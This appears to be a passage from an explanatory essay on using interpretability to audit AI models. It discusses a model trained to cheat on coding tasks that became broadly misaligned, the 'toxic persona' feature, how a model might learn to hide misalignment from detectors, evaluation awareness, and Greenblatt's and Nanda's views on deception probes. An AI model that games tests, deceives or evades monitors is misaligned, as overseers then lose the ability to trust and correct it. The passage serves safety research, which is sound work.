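The lens researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. They compared four versions of it on 40 ordinary coding prompts. One prompt only asked for a function to check credit card numbers, but the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its response with "I". For a clean version, the lens showed essentially no such words on any of the prompts.

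The words already appeared in a version trained only on documents describing ways to cheat, before the training that rewarded cheating. They grew stronger with that training and weaker after safety training. So the signal alone can't distinguish a model that cheats from one that has merely learned about cheating. It did show that something remained after safety training, which matters because the model's behaviour looked fine in chat-like tests while it still misbehaved on coding tasks. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing in any version.

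OpenAI's 2025 study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* started from visible misbehaviour and looked for its cause inside the model. The researchers compared SAE features before and after training on narrow bad data, such as incorrect advice, then tested which of the strengthened features could change the model's behaviour. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them.

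The feature's name matters fairly little here, because other people can test the claim about behaviour without accepting the name. The study also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour. But the researchers could search for a cause because they had models that openly misbehaved. It is harder to know whether they would have noticed the feature in a model that was still behaving well.

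### Teaching a concept that has no name

All of these findings used words people already had. If a representation corresponds to no familiar concept, an auditor can't write a description of it for others to check. People might still learn the concept from examples, as children learn many concepts before anyone defines them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from a worse line it had considered. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible internal representations.

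The researchers narrowed down the candidate concepts with two filters, neither of which required anyone to say what a concept was. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker chess network improved at related positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied positions that showed AlphaZero's preferred moves but gave no definition of the concepts, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

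The study had only four players. If each was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. Practice may also account for part of the gain. The study is therefore modest evidence that a person can learn an unnamed concept from a network, though it seems stronger than any comparable result for language models.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The students were among the best players in the world, and AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are a good standard for marking their answers. Researchers who found an unnamed concept in a language model and suspected it was connected with deception would have no such standard. Even if a few experts learned to recognise the concept, they would still have to persuade a board or regulator that had not learned to recognise it.

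### Evidence that persuades other people

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's activations will usually fail to persuade people that the model is misaligned. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are trying to cause harm. Greenblatt starts from the hope that a developer will catch an AI doing something terrible and show others the evidence, prompting a strong response such as withdrawing the system. Tools that read activations seem to offer such evidence earlier, before the AI has done anything that people can recognise as bad.

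Greenblatt asks the reader to imagine a tool that indicates an action will have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Nobody can see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. He doubts that decision-makers would make large sacrifices based on this result, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. He expects the same reluctance when a deception probe fires suspiciously. He thinks persuasive evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

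Greenblatt doesn't test this prediction about people, but the hidden-objective audit offers a small illustration. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused an earlier grading system and found that it gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals instead of its training data, so they had to add a rule to correct this. If a grader built for auditing experiments undervalues internal evidence, a company board with a product to sell probably will too.

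Greenblatt thinks internal evidence might be convincing if a tool reads malicious reasoning from the activations and that reasoning also predicts what the AI does. He also thinks internal evidence could help settle what a visible act of sabotage meant, as the NLA did with the false variable in the Mythos script, but that it would be only a minor or moderate part of the case.

He considers the tools useful in several other ways. Researchers could use them to find an input on which the AI does something plainly terrible, but they would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because enough searching can make almost any model look bad. The blackmail result is open to this suspicion. Staff who believed the internal evidence could tighten their own precautions without having to convince anyone else. A company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act if an agreed detector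 fired. That seems promising, since people would argue about the detector's reliability before they knew which answer would cost them money.

Using a detector to develop better training methods has drawn the sharpest objection. A reader of Greenblatt's essay replied that optimising against a detector would probably teach the model to hide its misalignment from the detector. Greenblatt implicitly answers this by requiring that the detector be robust enough. The amount of optimisation pressure probably matters too, since using a detector to choose between five training methods gives a model far less opportunity to evade it than using the detector to reward the model at every training step. Another reply described the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings better, so that "our deception probe is firing suspiciously" would alarm the right people.

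### How reliable can these tools become?

People would be easier to persuade if the tools rarely made mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. People often go further and argue that a deceptive AI can fake its words much more easily than its internal processing, so reading the processing is the reliable way to catch it.

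Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks people who make it judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability. Current interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to measure their progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, special-purpose rules alongside their cleaner structure. A capable AI might learn to arrange its processing so that a particular tool can't read it.

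His most important point for an auditor is that failing to find a deceptive mechanism shows very little, because nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule one out. Finding such a mechanism could still show that the model is dangerous. The NLA's record supports him, since it missed suspicion that the model had written in plain words a few tokens away.

Nanda doesn't claim that behavioural tests are more reliable. For AI far more capable than people, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable without a breakthrough, where "highly reliable" loosely means a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is also unsure how much to trust this forecast, since future AI systems might do much of the research.

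Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods. A method based on activations can improve the combination even if it is no more accurate than one that reads text, provided it fails in different cases, as the probe in Anthropic's weapons classifier seems to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

By the end of that year, his team had changed its work accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and had turned to tasks whose results researchers can measure on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple changes to the activations had been more effective than complex methods. Making a model less suspicious during a test fits both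 his argument and Greenblatt's, because the result is observable behaviour.

Some of Nanda's readers thought he was too pessimistic. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where deception might be. But researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding, and a part they think they understand could still contain something harmful that their description leaves out. Another reader proposed an easier task, which is to find out whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. NLAs may already provide this kind of relative measure for evaluation awareness, as long as their errors stay about the same between generations.

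A third objection is that a safe model and a dangerous one might behave identically in every test that people can devise. An unreliable internal signal may then be the only evidence available. Nanda's argument implies that such a signal would leave a lot of doubt, and Greenblatt's implies that few people would act on it. The signal would still be worth using, because a developer could restrict what the suspected model may do, watch it more closely and use the signal to decide where to look next for behaviour that others would recognise as dangerous.
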